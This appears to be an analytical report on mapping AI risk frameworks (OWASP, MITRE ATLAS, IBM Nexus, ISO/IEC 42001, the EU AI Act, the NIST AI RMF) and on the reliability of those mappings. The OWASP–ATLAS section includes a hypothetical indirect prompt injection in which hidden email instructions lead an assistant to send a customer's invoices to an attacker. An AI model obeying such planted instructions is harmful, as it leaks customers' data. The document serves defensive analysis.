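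An R is also hard to interpret, because it can mean either a broad match or a loose association. A general duty to manage an AI system's risks could cover every risk from agents and still get only an R because it is too broad. In the Secure Controls Framework, by contrast, a broad control gets the top score when it contains all of a narrower requirement.

Good evidence supports a more modest version of the finding, that the main binding frameworks contain little text written specifically for agents. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, before agents were common, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite two other analyses that found it poorly suited to them. The crosswalk adds only a little to this evidence, because a category made up of what is specific to agents will naturally match documents about agents most closely.

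### How IBM's Nexus tool records a link

IBM's Atlas is a list of risks, and Nexus is an open-source tool that connects them to other lists, tests and safeguards. Nexus stores its links in SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings. SSSOM is a format for recording where a link came from, and it works with SKOS relations. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, a guide for contributors, includes this sample link:

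| SSSOM field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Violent Crimes |
| Relation | Related match |
| Object | Harmful output |
| Justification | Manual mapping curation |
| Author | A placeholder email address |
| Date | 31 March 2025 |
| Comment | A sample mapping |

The "justification" is a label for the mapping method, so it doesn't explain why violent crimes and harmful output are related. According to Crosswalker's *SSSOM*, the justification is mandatory, but the author, date and a confidence score from 0 to 1 are optional. IBM's sample has no confidence score.

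Contributors can write links by hand or use either of two experimental methods to propose them. One converts each risk description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for similar lists. The other asks a language model whether two risks might be related. In IBM's example, the model's settings make its answers partly random, so repeating a query could produce different links. A sample script runs both methods and pools the results, but a contributor could learn more by first checking which links both methods proposed.

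IBM calls human verification essential and strongly recommends careful review before anyone uses or contributes a mapping. Its guide has no step for a second person to map the risks independently and no procedure for settling disagreements between reviewers.

The tool and the list behind it have changed quickly. In March 2025 the Atlas had four categories. By July, Bagehorn and colleagues had added a fifth for agentic AI, with 22 of the Atlas's 95 risks, so a mapping of the March version would have no rows for that category. IBM has since renamed the tool AI Atlas Nexus (IBM, *Concepts*). *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with nine risk taxonomies.

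IBM has also added the Eticas taxonomy to Nexus. If Nexus imports Eticas's links to IBM's Atlas, finding the same links in both places doesn't mean that two organisations reached the same judgement.

### Agreement, provenance and confidence

Neither Eticas nor IBM reports an agreement statistic for its links. The MIT repository's taxonomy page and December 2025 update don't give one for its coding of risks either. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that Eticas auditors review the mappings manually, and their paper calls the results tentative. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report positive informal feedback and more than 5,700 visits to their online demonstration, but neither is evidence that the links are correct.

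Agreement on MIT's coding would be fairly simple to measure: two people could independently assign the same 100 risks to subdomains and calculate kappa. Agreement on SKOS relations is harder to measure because the relations don't form a single scale. "Exact" and "close" are neighbours, but "broad" and "narrow" are opposites, so anyone calculating a weighted kappa has to decide how serious each kind of disagreement is.

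Without such a test, users have to rely on what the mapper recorded. This record, called provenance, helps them decide which links to check first. A user could set aside every link a language model proposed, or contact the author of a doubtful one. SSSOM's *Class* page for mappings includes fields for a reviewer and the version of each source. Recording the version is especially helpful when lists change often. IBM's hallucination page specifies version 1.1 of OWASP's list, so a reader can see that the link needs checking against the 2025 edition.

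Provenance is less helpful for judging whether a link is correct. "Manual mapping curation" means a person made the link, but that person might have studied both definitions or only glanced at the titles. Provenance can also be incomplete for links that software derives from other links. SSSOM has a label for these derived links, but it had no field for recording their source links until *Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM* proposed one. Without that field, a user who finds an error in one link can't easily tell which others depend on it.

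A confidence score records how sure the mapper is that a link is true. The SSSOM specification, published by Mapping Commons, has a separate field for semantic similarity, and users shouldn't treat one as the other. The descriptions of hallucination and overreliance might get a high similarity score because both mention people believing false output, even though they are different risks. A confidence of 0.9 is informative only if about 90 out of 100 links with that score are correct. Checking this would require experts to judge a sample of the links without seeing the scores.

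## Mapping OWASP's lists to MITRE ATLAS

Most entries on OWASP's list for language-model applications describe a weakness in the application, which a developer can look for and try to fix. A MITRE ATLAS technique describes a step an attacker takes. Attackers can often exploit one weakness in several ways, and a single step may exploit several weaknesses, so the two lists can't match one to one.

In a hypothetical example, a company has an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can send replies. An attacker learns from a conference talk which model the assistant uses, then sends the company an email with hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and forwards a customer's invoices to the attacker.

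At least three entries on OWASP's 2026 list apply here. The attack is a prompt injection, because text in an email changed what the model did. It succeeded because of excessive agency, which let the assistant send files to a stranger without anyone's approval. The result was sensitive information disclosure. ATLAS divides the same attack by stage. Learning about the model is reconnaissance, writing the hidden instructions is preparation, the email takes effect at the execution stage, and sending out the invoices is exfiltration.

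The assistant's excessive permissions existed before the attack, so they aren't a step in it. OWASP has no entry for the attacker's research, such as watching a conference talk, because it isn't something a developer can fix. A mapper could fill these gaps only by reading a definition too broadly.

### Following prompt injection to a safeguard

OWASP and ATLAS both list prompt injection by name, but they define it differently. OWASP's definition, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, covers input from a legitimate or malicious user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. ATLAS's technique, AML.T0051, always involves an adversary. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces ATLAS data, lists three variants of the technique: direct, where the attacker types the prompt; indirect, where the model reads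 it in another source; and triggered, where a user action or system event sets it off.

Getting from OWASP's entry to an ATLAS mitigation takes at least six judgements.

| Judgement | One defensible answer | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Which OWASP list applies? | The LLM list, entry LLM01 | The agentic list, entry ASI01 (agent goal hijack) |
| Do accidents count? | Yes, so OWASP's entry is broader than the technique | No, compare attacks only |
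| Which techniques belong? | AML.T0051 alone | Also techniques for crafting or disguising the prompt |
| At what level of detail? | The whole technique | Only the indirect variant |
| How does the technique relate to the weakness? | It exploits the weakness | The two are related in some unspecified way |
| What must a mitigation do? | Block the attack | Block it or detect it |

According to Respan, a software vendor, OWASP assigns a risk to the LLM list while the model is a component of an application, and to the agentic list once the model has tools, memory and downstream effects. The email assistant is near that boundary. OWASP advises people to read both lists, which is sensible but doesn't settle where a mapper should put the link.

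The variant determines where a safeguard has to work. A filter on the assistant's chat window would catch some direct injections but would not scan the attacker's email. A row that links LLM01 to the whole technique does not show this difference.

The mitigations also do different jobs. PromptRiskDB lists both guardrails (AML.M0020) and logging (AML.M0024) for this technique. Guardrails might block the hidden instructions, while logging can help identify unsafe prompts but, on its own, might only record the loss of the invoices without preventing it.

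OWASP prefers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. For the email assistant, that could mean requiring approval before it sends files to a new address. A mapper who stopped at guardrails and logging would miss this control, which is also a remedy for excessive agency.

Published mappings differ on prompt injection. The three compared here all include AML.T0051, but each pairs it with a different second technique. The related frameworks section of OWASP's 2025 list adds AML.T0054, on jailbreaking. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an online guide that maps 30 OWASP entries, adds AML.T0043, on crafting adversarial data. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* adds AML.T0068, on disguising prompts. Any two of these mappings list three distinct techniques between them and share one, an overlap of 33%.

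This comparison covers only one row, and the last of the three mappings links a whole group of risks rather than prompt injection alone. The makers may also have seen one another's work. All three mappings include AML.T0051, which anyone searching ATLAS for "prompt injection" would find, but they differ on techniques whose names don't match the risk's.

*The Ultimate Defense Strategy*, a blog post, skips techniques and links prompt injection directly to two mitigations, guardrails and guidelines for generative AI. This suits readers who only want something to implement, but without the techniques, they can't see which variant of the attack each mitigation is supposed to stop.

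### Fifty-two case studies coded against OWASP's list

Another way to compare the lists is to see which entries fit real and simulated attacks. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, examined 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10. They used directed content analysis, in which researchers start with existing categories and look for them in the material. They presented the study as an emerging research paper at AMCIS, an information systems conference.

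Ogbanufe and Agrawal found "substantial but uneven alignment". Their abstract doesn't give the number of coders, their rate of agreement or the number of cases in each category, so "substantial" could mean many things. If a case counts as aligned when it fits any of ten broad categories, most attacks on language models would probably qualify. Coders who start with OWASP's categories are also more likely to find them. With the email assistant, one coder might record only prompt injection and another might record all three weaknesses. Both would call the case aligned, so the alignment figure could be high even if coders often disagreed about which weaknesses were present.

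They report three kinds of gap, which call for different responses.

- **Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in ATLAS.** Misinformation would be an obvious candidate, because a model can produce it without an attacker. A mapper should generally leave such a row blank or note that the link covers only deliberate cases.
- **Some vulnerabilities are specific to a modality,** meaning a type of input such as images or audio. One ATLAS case study describes two people in China who fed false video to a government facial recognition system. OWASP's list for language-model applications has no natural place for this attack, so a company with such a system needs another list.
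- **OWASP doesn't capture how adversaries prepare.** This follows from the purpose of its list. Preparation is still useful to a security team, which might spot someone probing a model before the attack begins.

The first gap is the easiest to misinterpret because ATLAS case studies aren't a random sample of attacks. They include researchers' exercises as well as real incidents, and someone had to notice each one, understand it and be willing to publish the details. Cunningham and colleagues at MITRE have added a filter to ATLAS for how mature each technique is, which helps readers separate real attacks from demonstrations. PromptRiskDB, for example, lists prompt injection as "realized", meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents. Attacks that nobody reported are still missing from ATLAS.

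OWASP had the same difficulty with its own data. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which publishes OWASP's AI lists, says it tested expert opinion for the 2026 edition against thousands of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone, yet practitioners ranked it first. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but people may also record an attack by its result, such as a data leak, without learning that an injected prompt caused it.

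Misinformation is among the top risks by incident count in OWASP's data, but an analyst who used only ATLAS cases could easily conclude that it is rare.

Fifty-two cases is also a small number. Even if they were a random sample, a category that appeared in none of them could still account for up to about 6% of all attacks, at the 95% confidence level. The true uncertainty is larger, because nobody knows how the selection of cases affects the result.

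### How the 2026 edition breaks older tables

OWASP's codes are ranks (LLM03 is the third risk on the list), so they change whenever the ranking does. ATLAS numbers, such as AML.T0051, are only labels, unrelated to how serious a technique is.

OWASP published a new edition of the LLM list in August 2026. The order below comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP.

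| Code | Risk in the 2025 edition | Risk in the 2026 edition | New code for the 2025 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | LLM01 |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 |
| LLM03 | Supply chain | Excessive agency | LLM04 |
| LLM04 | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain | LLM05 |
| LLM05 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning | LLM10 |
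| LLM06 | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption | LLM03 |
| LLM07 | System prompt leakage | Misinformation | LLM08, with a broader scope |
| LLM08 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure | LLM09 |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM07 |
| LLM10 | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling | LLM06 |

Eight of the ten codes now refer to a different risk. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's web page for the new edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), mentions "updated rankings" but doesn't list them. A supporter quoted in OWASP's announcement puts excessive agency third, and CyberSaint, a compliance software vendor, lists it as LLM03:2026, up from sixth. Infosecurity Magazine reports new ranks for five risks, all of which match SC Media's.

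Copying the codes from a secondary source is risky. Cyber Security News prints a different order, with misinformation eighth, hidden context exposure ninth and unbounded consumption tenth. This is almost certainly a mistake, but a mapper who relied on that article would have the wrong code for all three. OWASP's website can cause confusion too. The security company DeepStrike found that the main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026.

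Some of the resulting errors are easy to spot. If an old row links LLM10 to an attack that runs up a company's computing bill, a reader using the new list will wonder what the attack has to do with improper output handling. Other errors are harder to notice because the link still looks plausible. An old row might link LLM04, which was then data and model poisoning, to ATLAS's technique for poisoning training data. In the new list, LLM04 is supply chain risk, and OWASP includes poisoned third-party components in that entry, so the reader has no reason to suspect that the mapper meant a different risk.

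Old codes could also distort a test of agreement. Suppose two people assign 100 incidents to OWASP's list, ten to each risk, and make identical judgements. If one records 2025 codes and the other 2026 codes, their codes will match on only 20 incidents. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, will be (0.2 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.11.

Writing the year after the code, as OWASP does in "LLM05:2025", prevents these errors, but people often leave it out. Without a year, LLM03 has had three meanings, including training data poisoning in version 1.1.

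A program can translate the codes from one edition to the next, but it can't update every link, because the meaning of some risks has also changed. System prompt leakage has become hidden context exposure, which also covers developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information that users aren't meant to see. ATLAS's technique for extracting a system prompt closely matched the old entry but covers only part of the new one, so a person has to look for other techniques that expose the rest.

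### The open GenAI Security Crosswalk

All these problems arise at once in OWASP's largest mapping project. *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, by Guilherme Junior, describes version 2.0.0 of the project, which maps 41 entries to more than 20 frameworks. Ten entries come from the 2025 LLM list, ten from the agentic list and 21 from OWASP's list of data security risks.

The crosswalk's framework count varies by source. The package description for version 2.0.0 gives 17, the introduction gives 20, and the table of source lists gives 23 for each of the top tens and 21 for the data risks. These counts differ partly because some frameworks apply to only one or two lists. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* page gives 21 frameworks for the same 41 entries. The project has since grown to 51 entries from four lists and 25 frameworks, according to OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry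 Framework Crosswalk* (2026), from September. A coverage figure for this crosswalk therefore needs a version number.

Version 2.0.0 has 67 mapping files, one for each combination of list and framework. Filling them all requires a decision on each of 901 combinations of entry and framework, before anyone chooses individual controls. Each file is supposed to list the controls from a framework that address a given vulnerability. This format works for a catalog of safeguards but not for ATLAS techniques, which exploit vulnerabilities. A program that treated every linked item as a control would therefore list attacks among a company's defences. The ATLAS file needs either its own relationship type or links to ATLAS mitigations instead of techniques.

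Contributors write the mappings as text files from a shared template. A script checks that each file has the right sections, links and counts, and another converts the files into data that other software can use. Automated checks run when someone proposes a change, and a weekly job looks for updates to the source documents. The project keeps a changelog and written rules on maintainers' roles and decision-making.

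The GenAI Security Crosswalk is much better maintained than the NIST-hosted crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, whose column heading still refers to a draft. The project also treats some mapping errors as security problems. Under its *Security Policy*, people can report mappings that misrepresent compliance obligations, for example by citing the wrong article of the EU AI Act. The policy sets targets for responding to reports, and maintainers record corrections in the changelog.

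A wrong article number is fairly easy to prove, but a weak link is harder to report because the reporter and the maintainer may interpret "address" differently. The validation script can't resolve this disagreement, since a bad link can be in the right section and have a working URL. None of the scripts in version 2.0.0 compares one person's mapping with another's.

The renumbering could cause serious problems for this project because other tools depend on its codes. File names such as "LLM_MITREATLAS" contain no year, and users query incidents by codes such as LLM01. One set of security tests links its reconnaissance stage to LLM07. In the 2025 edition, that code meant system prompt leakage, which is sensible to look for while studying a target. If someone updated the list but not the tests, LLM07 would point to misinformation instead.

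The project's web app offers to score a company's coverage in 60 seconds. Users select the frameworks they implement, and the app shows their gaps. But a company can follow a framework without implementing every control that the crosswalk links to a risk. Users can also upload results from security tests, which are better evidence because they concern the company's own system.

Other projects are more explicit about the limits of their links. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, calls its mappings a "best-effort initial population" and warns that they aren't authoritative. Its contributors read each risk and control description, matched it to frameworks by attack technique, impact and examples, and compared the results with published research. This comparison can catch implausible links, but it isn't a second independent mapping.

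### Agreement when people map to ATT&CK

Researchers have measured agreement much more often for ATT&CK, the older MITRE catalog on which ATLAS is modelled. In most of these studies, people read reports of cyberattacks and label the techniques the attackers used. The results depend heavily on what the labellers were given and which decisions the researchers counted.

*AnnoCTR* (2024) compared the techniques that two annotators found in each of nine documents and reported an average F1 of 54%. F1 is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items on both lists. An F1 of 54% corresponds to both annotators finding roughly 37% of the techniques that either of them found. The second annotator had received extensive training on a similar task in another field, but this task requires detailed knowledge of ATT&CK.

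*CTI-HAL* (2025) reports a more favourable result, an average of 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. One worked example shows how much agreement depends on which decisions are counted. Two annotators labelled the same report, producing 22 and 19 annotations. Under one method of matching passages, 11 annotations overlapped and the annotators agreed on 8 of them, for an alpha of 0.67. But together they made 30 different annotations, so they fully agreed on only 8 of 30, or 27%. The alpha seems to measure agreement on the passages both people marked and to leave out disagreement about which passages to mark.

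A crosswalk user needs to know whether two mappers would include the same links and whether they would label those links the same way. Agreement on labels is little reassurance if a second mapper would have left out half of the links.

Agreement also looks better after people reconsider their labels. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two annotators labelled sentences with techniques, then re-examined the 981 sentences where agreement was low, about half the total. Afterwards, the mean kappa was 0.68 across 114 techniques, but agreement on 49 of them (43%) was still below the researchers' target of 0.7. An average can therefore obscure many techniques that people find hard to tell apart.

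*CTI2TTP* (2026) reports the highest kappa, 0.76, measured before any disagreements were resolved. Annotators decided whether each technique was present in each sentence. On a second dataset, the researchers calculated kappa only for the contested cases and still got 0.74. Clear instructions and a well-defined unit of text probably improve agreement, but differences between the datasets make it hard to tell how much.

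Checking existing labels is different from choosing them from scratch, and probably easier. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two cybersecurity researchers rated existing labels in 25 reports, including 147 links to ATT&CK techniques, on a three-point scale. Their weighted kappa for the ATT&CK links was 0.67. This task resembles expert review of a finished crosswalk, so the figure doesn't show whether the researchers would have chosen the same techniques on their own.

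Several of these papers describe their results as "substantial" agreement, the label Landis and Koch gave in 1977 to kappas from 0.61 to 0.80. Two people can reach that range even if each leaves out many of the passages the other marks, as the *CTI-HAL* example shows, so the label is weak evidence that one person's table could replace another's.

The closest study to an actual crosswalk is *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), which links ATT&CK techniques to controls for securing software supply chains. An earlier dataset covered some techniques, and the researchers mapped another 44 by hand. Two of them independently compared the descriptions of the techniques and their mitigations with the controls' objectives and assessment questions. A third researcher decided the 26 cases where they disagreed, but that raw count can't be compared with a kappa.

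That study also shows how disagreement over techniques can affect the choice of controls. The researchers used the techniques in a report to work out which controls would have helped, so a missed technique could lead to a missed control. The same can happen in mapping OWASP to ATLAS, where a mapper who overlooks indirect prompt injection will not reach the safeguards against it.

These results carry over best to studies like Ogbanufe and Agrawal's, where people read about an attack and assign it to categories. ATLAS has the same structure of tactics and techniques as ATT&CK, and its reconnaissance tactic refers to the ATT&CK version. ATLAS is also smaller, so annotators have fewer techniques to choose from, but it is newer, changes quickly, and has fewer experienced users. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

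Findings from incident reports carry over less well to tables that link one list to another. An incident report contains facts about what the attacker did, whereas a mapper comparing two definitions has to imagine the attacks each might cover. That probably makes agreement worse for broad entries such as excessive agency, and better for entries that share a name. A direct test would take little work, because ten OWASP entries and about 100 ATLAS techniques make roughly 1,000 pairs, most of which two people could dismiss quickly. They should work independently from the same editions and report overlap as well as kappa.

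## Merging three AI governance frameworks into twelve controls

An organisation that works with several AI frameworks can merge them into one list of controls rather than just link them. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) does this for transport systems such as smart traffic signals and driver assistance. It merges 154 obligations (55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the EU AI Act and 62 from NIST's AI RMF) into 12 controls. A set of 20 documents serves as evidence for all three frameworks. Each control is also assigned to the vehicle, the roadside or the cloud, because a car maker, a road authority and a cloud operator may each run part of the same system.

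Mistakes matter more in a merged list than in an ordinary crosswalk. A crosswalk shows both elements in each row, so a reader who doubts a match can compare them. Staff who work from a merged list mostly see the new wording, so an obligation that the mapper misread can drop out of their work unnoticed. UGAF-ITS links each control to its sources, but this helps only if the links are correct.

### Three tests for merging two obligations

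Butt and colleagues first break each document into single obligations that an assessor could check separately. They label each one with a subject area, the type of evidence it needs and several other properties. Then they apply three tests to pairs of obligations:

- **Intent:** Do both obligations concern the same thing, such as a dataset or a risk register, and require the same action on it? If not, they don't merge, however similar their wording.
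- **Evidence:** Would one document satisfy an assessor who asked about either obligation? If not, they can still merge, but the control needs more than one document.
- **Strictness:** Does everyone who meets one obligation also meet the other?

Under the strictness test, two obligations are interchangeable if meeting either one guarantees meeting the other. If the guarantee holds in only one direction, as with the two rules on two-factor login, the merged control uses the wording of the stricter obligation. If neither obligation guarantees the other, the control requires both. These results correspond closely to NIST's "equal", "subset of" and "intersects with", judged by what it takes to comply.

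The tests improve on most published crosswalks because a second mapper would know which questions to answer. The intent test would also have removed some weak links in the NIST-hosted table, such as the one between AI inventories and records of computing resources.

Answering each of the three tests takes judgement. Once someone has the answers, they determine how to classify a pair "without further judgment", as Butt and colleagues say. The researchers fix a list of things that obligations can concern, but they have only five broad types of action, such as "preventive" and "monitoring". One mapper might treat checking that data is representative and checking it for bias as a single action, and another might treat them as two.

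When the frameworks conflict, the merged control adopts the strictest obligation that the organisations running the system can carry out. In risk assessment, for instance, the AI Act's requirement for a continuous process takes precedence over ISO's periodic reviews and NIST's voluntary guidance. A log records each decision, so users can find out why a control is stricter than one of its sources.

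### How the data-quality obligations split in two

Butt and colleagues trace one group of 12 obligations. Four come from ISO/IEC 42001, five from Article 10 of the AI Act, and three from the AI RMF (Map 2.1 to 2.3). They say that all 12 concern the dataset but require different actions. One action is making sure that the data is relevant, representative and complete, and another is examining it for unfair bias. The group therefore fails the intent test, so they split it into two controls, Data Quality Assurance and Bias Detection & Mitigation.

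The split makes practical sense. A roadside camera system could be trained on accurate, complete records of a city's traffic and still detect wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians. A team with a single control for data might check only the records and miss this problem.

The researchers judge Article 10 to be the strictest source in the data-quality group, so they take the control's wording from it. Article 10(5) permits the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias under certain conditions. The other frameworks have no counterpart to this paragraph, so the researchers keep it as an extension specific to the AI Act. Both controls use the same document, the Data Quality Report, so separating them adds no paperwork.

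The individual obligations fit this account less well. NIST's Map 2.1 covers defining the tasks an AI system will support, and Map 2.2 covers documenting the system's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output. Only Map 2.3 mentions data, listing data collection and selection among several testing considerations. Butt and colleagues assign ISO's control A.7.4, titled "Quality of data for AI systems", to bias instead of quality.

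The example starts with 12 obligations, but the finished data-quality control links back to only nine. One of those nine, Measure 2.6, wasn't among the original 12 and is about evaluating a system for safety risks.

Butt and colleagues' finding that Article 10 of the AI Act is stricter than ISO's data controls is also doubtful. They say that any implementation satisfying Article 10 also satisfies those controls. But as Dhiman points out, the AI Act regulates particular systems and the people responsible for them, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's management system. A company could follow Article 10 for its one high-risk system and still fail ISO's controls by neglecting the data behind other AI systems covered by its ISO certificate.

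### What the headline results count

The researchers wrote a program that applies the merged catalog to a description of a transport system. They report three main results for systems with vehicle, roadside and cloud components.

| Result | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 91.7% | Selected obligations that an active control addresses, averaged over the three frameworks |
| Traceability | 100% | Links in the catalog that lead to another entry in the catalog |
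| Fewer documents | 45.9% | 20 merged documents, compared with 37 for three separate compliance programmes |

The program needs only a short file listing each AI component, where it runs, its risk level and who owns it. It doesn't check whether anyone has implemented the controls, so a city with none in place would still get 91.7%. Butt and colleagues write that the results don't establish "operational compliance readiness", which nobody has yet tested with practitioners. They also wrote the four test systems themselves, and no transport operator reviewed them.

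Coverage hardly varies between these systems, so the figure mostly reflects the catalog. An urban intersection with 12 AI components and a highway with 7 both score 91.7%. A rural intersection with 2 components scores 88.1%, because it has no cloud operator and the program switches off the control on assessing suppliers.

To separate the urban and highway systems, the researchers add a "depth" score based on the number of components per location, the share that are high-risk, and the number of owners. The urban intersection has the maximum value on all three measures, so their formula gives it 1.00, but they report 0.94.

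#### Changing the denominator

The researchers measured coverage only over the obligations they selected, which left out about eight AI Act obligations and ten of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. The table below shows coverage if the omitted items count as uncovered. The numbers of covered obligations are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Framework | Covered | Selected | Reported coverage | All obligations | Coverage of all |
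|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 52 | 55 | 94.5% | Not adjusted | 94.5% |
| EU AI Act | 34 | 37 | 91.9% | About 45 | About 76% |
| AI RMF | 55 | 62 | 88.7% | 72 | 76% |
| Average | | | 91.7% | | About 82% |

The ISO figure could fall as well, because the 55 ISO items include only a selection of the requirements in clauses 4 to 10.

Whether the excluded items belong in the denominator depends on what a reader wants to know. Some of the AI Act obligations fall on regulators and assessment bodies, so a traffic authority can't carry them out. The AI RMF exclusions are harder to defend. Butt and colleagues describe them as stakeholder engagement and organisational profiling, and cite Govern 1 and Govern 2 for the latter. Those two categories contain ten subcategories between them, including keeping an inventory of AI systems and decommissioning them safely, both of which an organisation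 that runs traffic signals needs to do.

It also isn't certain that these are the ten excluded subcategories. They include Govern 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, which the merged documentation control links to, so those three would be both excluded from the catalog and part of it. A list of the excluded subcategories would settle this.

#### How 154 obligations can all resolve while 13 stay uncovered

Butt and colleagues say that each of the 154 obligations maps to at least one control. All 12 controls are active in a system with vehicle, roadside and cloud components, so coverage should apparently be 100%. But the reported percentages correspond to 52 + 34 + 55 = 141 covered obligations, which leaves 13 unaccounted for. In the data-quality example, 141 is also given as the number of links the program verified.

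The most likely explanation is that "resolve" and "cover" mean different things. The researchers attribute the ISO gaps to internal audits and management reviews, which their technical controls don't address. They may have assigned these obligations to the closest control while still counting them as gaps, but they don't reconcile the two figures.

If this explanation is right, the 100% traceability figure covers 141 obligations and excludes the other 13. A catalog could reach 100% by leaving out every difficult case, because obligations without links aren't counted.

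#### Which documents disappear

The baseline of 37 documents is the researchers' estimate of how many a company would write if it handled each framework separately: 15 for ISO/IEC 42001, 12 for the AI Act and 10 for the AI RMF. They list every document, so readers can challenge the estimate. They also report that the reduction would be 39.4% with a baseline of 33 documents and 51.2% with 41.

There is a good case for using 33 documents as the baseline instead of 37. Four of the 37 support none of the 12 controls: internal audit results, management review records, the AI Act's declaration of conformity and registration record, and a record of governance roles. Merging the controls doesn't remove the need for an audit, so these documents shouldn't count as savings. Excluding them from the baseline gives a reduction from 33 documents to 20, or 39.4%. Adding them to the merged set instead gives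 a reduction from 37 to 24, or 35%.

Butt and colleagues call the result a reduction in "documentation volume", but they count documents, not pages or hours of work. One of the merged documents is a technical file with sections for all three frameworks. Combining several short documents into one long one lowers the count and may make information easier to find, but it doesn't save much writing.

### Eight, twelve or thirty-six controls

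Butt and colleagues regrouped the same 154 obligations in two other ways to find out how much the number of controls matters.

| Grouping | Controls | Reduction in number of items | Controls drawing on all three frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control per subject area | 8 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Published catalog | 12 | 92.2% | 100% |
| Merging only within each framework | 36 | 76.6% | 0% |

Nothing in their results favours 12 controls over eight. Both versions draw on all three frameworks, use the same documents, and have the same patterns of vehicle, roadside and cloud controls. The reduction is slightly larger with eight, but only because eight is a smaller number. The researchers acknowledge all this but defend 12 because eight would force them to combine activities that happen at different times and may belong to different teams, such as designing human oversight and operating an override.

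That is a good reason, but it means the measurements don't show whether a merge was careful or crude. Data quality and bias would share a control in the smaller catalog, and no reported figure would get worse. In the extreme case, merging all 154 obligations into one control called "manage AI responsibly" would give a reduction of 99.4%, and 100% of the controls would draw on all three frameworks.

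Butt and colleagues made the version with 36 controls by forbidding merges between frameworks, so no control in it could draw on all three. They conclude from the lack of such controls that finer grouping "fails decisively," but their method guaranteed that result. A fairer test would use perhaps 20 or 25 controls, with narrower actions but merges between frameworks still allowed. Such a catalog might keep much of the overlap and lose less of the original meaning.

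### Annex A numbers that don't exist

A more basic problem is that Butt and colleagues link their merged controls to ISO/IEC 42001 Annex A numbers as high as A.18, although the annex has only nine control areas, as they say themselves. The Secure Controls Framework lists these areas as A.2 to A.10, ending with A.10.4 on customers. The NIST-hosted crosswalk uses the same numbering for the matching guidance in Annex B.

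| Merged control | Annex A number cited | What the standard has there |
|---|---|---|
| System documentation | A.12 | Nothing |
| Transparency communication | A.13–A.14 | Nothing |
| Human oversight design | A.15.1–A.15.2 | Nothing |
| Override and intervention | A.15.3–A.15.4 | Nothing |
| Incident response | A.16–A.17 | Nothing |
| Supplier AI assessment | A.18 | Nothing |
| Accuracy validation | A.9 | Use of AI systems |
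| Robustness and security | A.10 | Third-party and customer relationships |

Half of the 12 controls cite Annex A numbers that don't exist. Two more cite areas that exist but cover other subjects. For example, Annex A covers suppliers in A.10.3, but the catalog cites A.10 for robustness and A.18, which doesn't exist, for suppliers.

Some of these may be misnumbered references to real provisions. A.8, on information for interested parties, would be a reasonable source for the transparency control. The human oversight reference is harder to correct. Butt and colleagues compare Article 14 of the AI Act with "Annex A.15", find that meeting either one doesn't guarantee meeting the other, and conclude that the merged controls must require both. Since there is no A.15, a reader can't tell which ISO text they compared or check the result of the strictness test.

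The errors also affect the claim that every control draws on all three frameworks. In the printed catalog, three controls (transparency, override, and supplier assessment) have no ISO source other than the nonexistent numbers. Without those numbers, nine of the 12 controls (75%) would draw on all three frameworks.

The Annex A numbers in the printed catalog correspond to only 12 of the 38 real controls (32%), which makes the reported 94.5% hard to check. The true coverage may be higher than 32%, because the printed catalog seems to be abbreviated. For example, it shows seven ISO items under risk management, where the researchers count 23.

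#### Why a test for broken links can't find them

The program tests traceability by following links in its own catalog from an obligation to a control to a document, and then back again. If the catalog's entry A.15.3 links to the override control, the link works. Renaming A.15.3 to A.99.3 throughout the catalog wouldn't change the result, because the test doesn't check entries against the standard itself.

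Finding the nonexistent numbers requires a separate list of the standard's real ones. Annex A's list has 38 entries, so the check would take a few minutes to write. It would catch A.15 but not A.9 or A.10, which exist. Somebody has to read at least the title of A.10 to notice that it has nothing to do with robustness.

Butt and colleagues accurately describe their test as a check that the catalog is internally consistent, and say that it can't show whether experts would agree with the links. But a reader who sees "100% traceability" might wrongly assume that every link leads to the right passage.

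#### Wrong numbers in other AI crosswalks

The crosswalk in *AAGATE* (2025), which describes a platform for governing AI agents, has the same problem as UGAF-ITS. It links a kill switch and related features to clauses 8.6 and 8.7 of ISO/IEC 42001, but clause 8 ends at 8.4.

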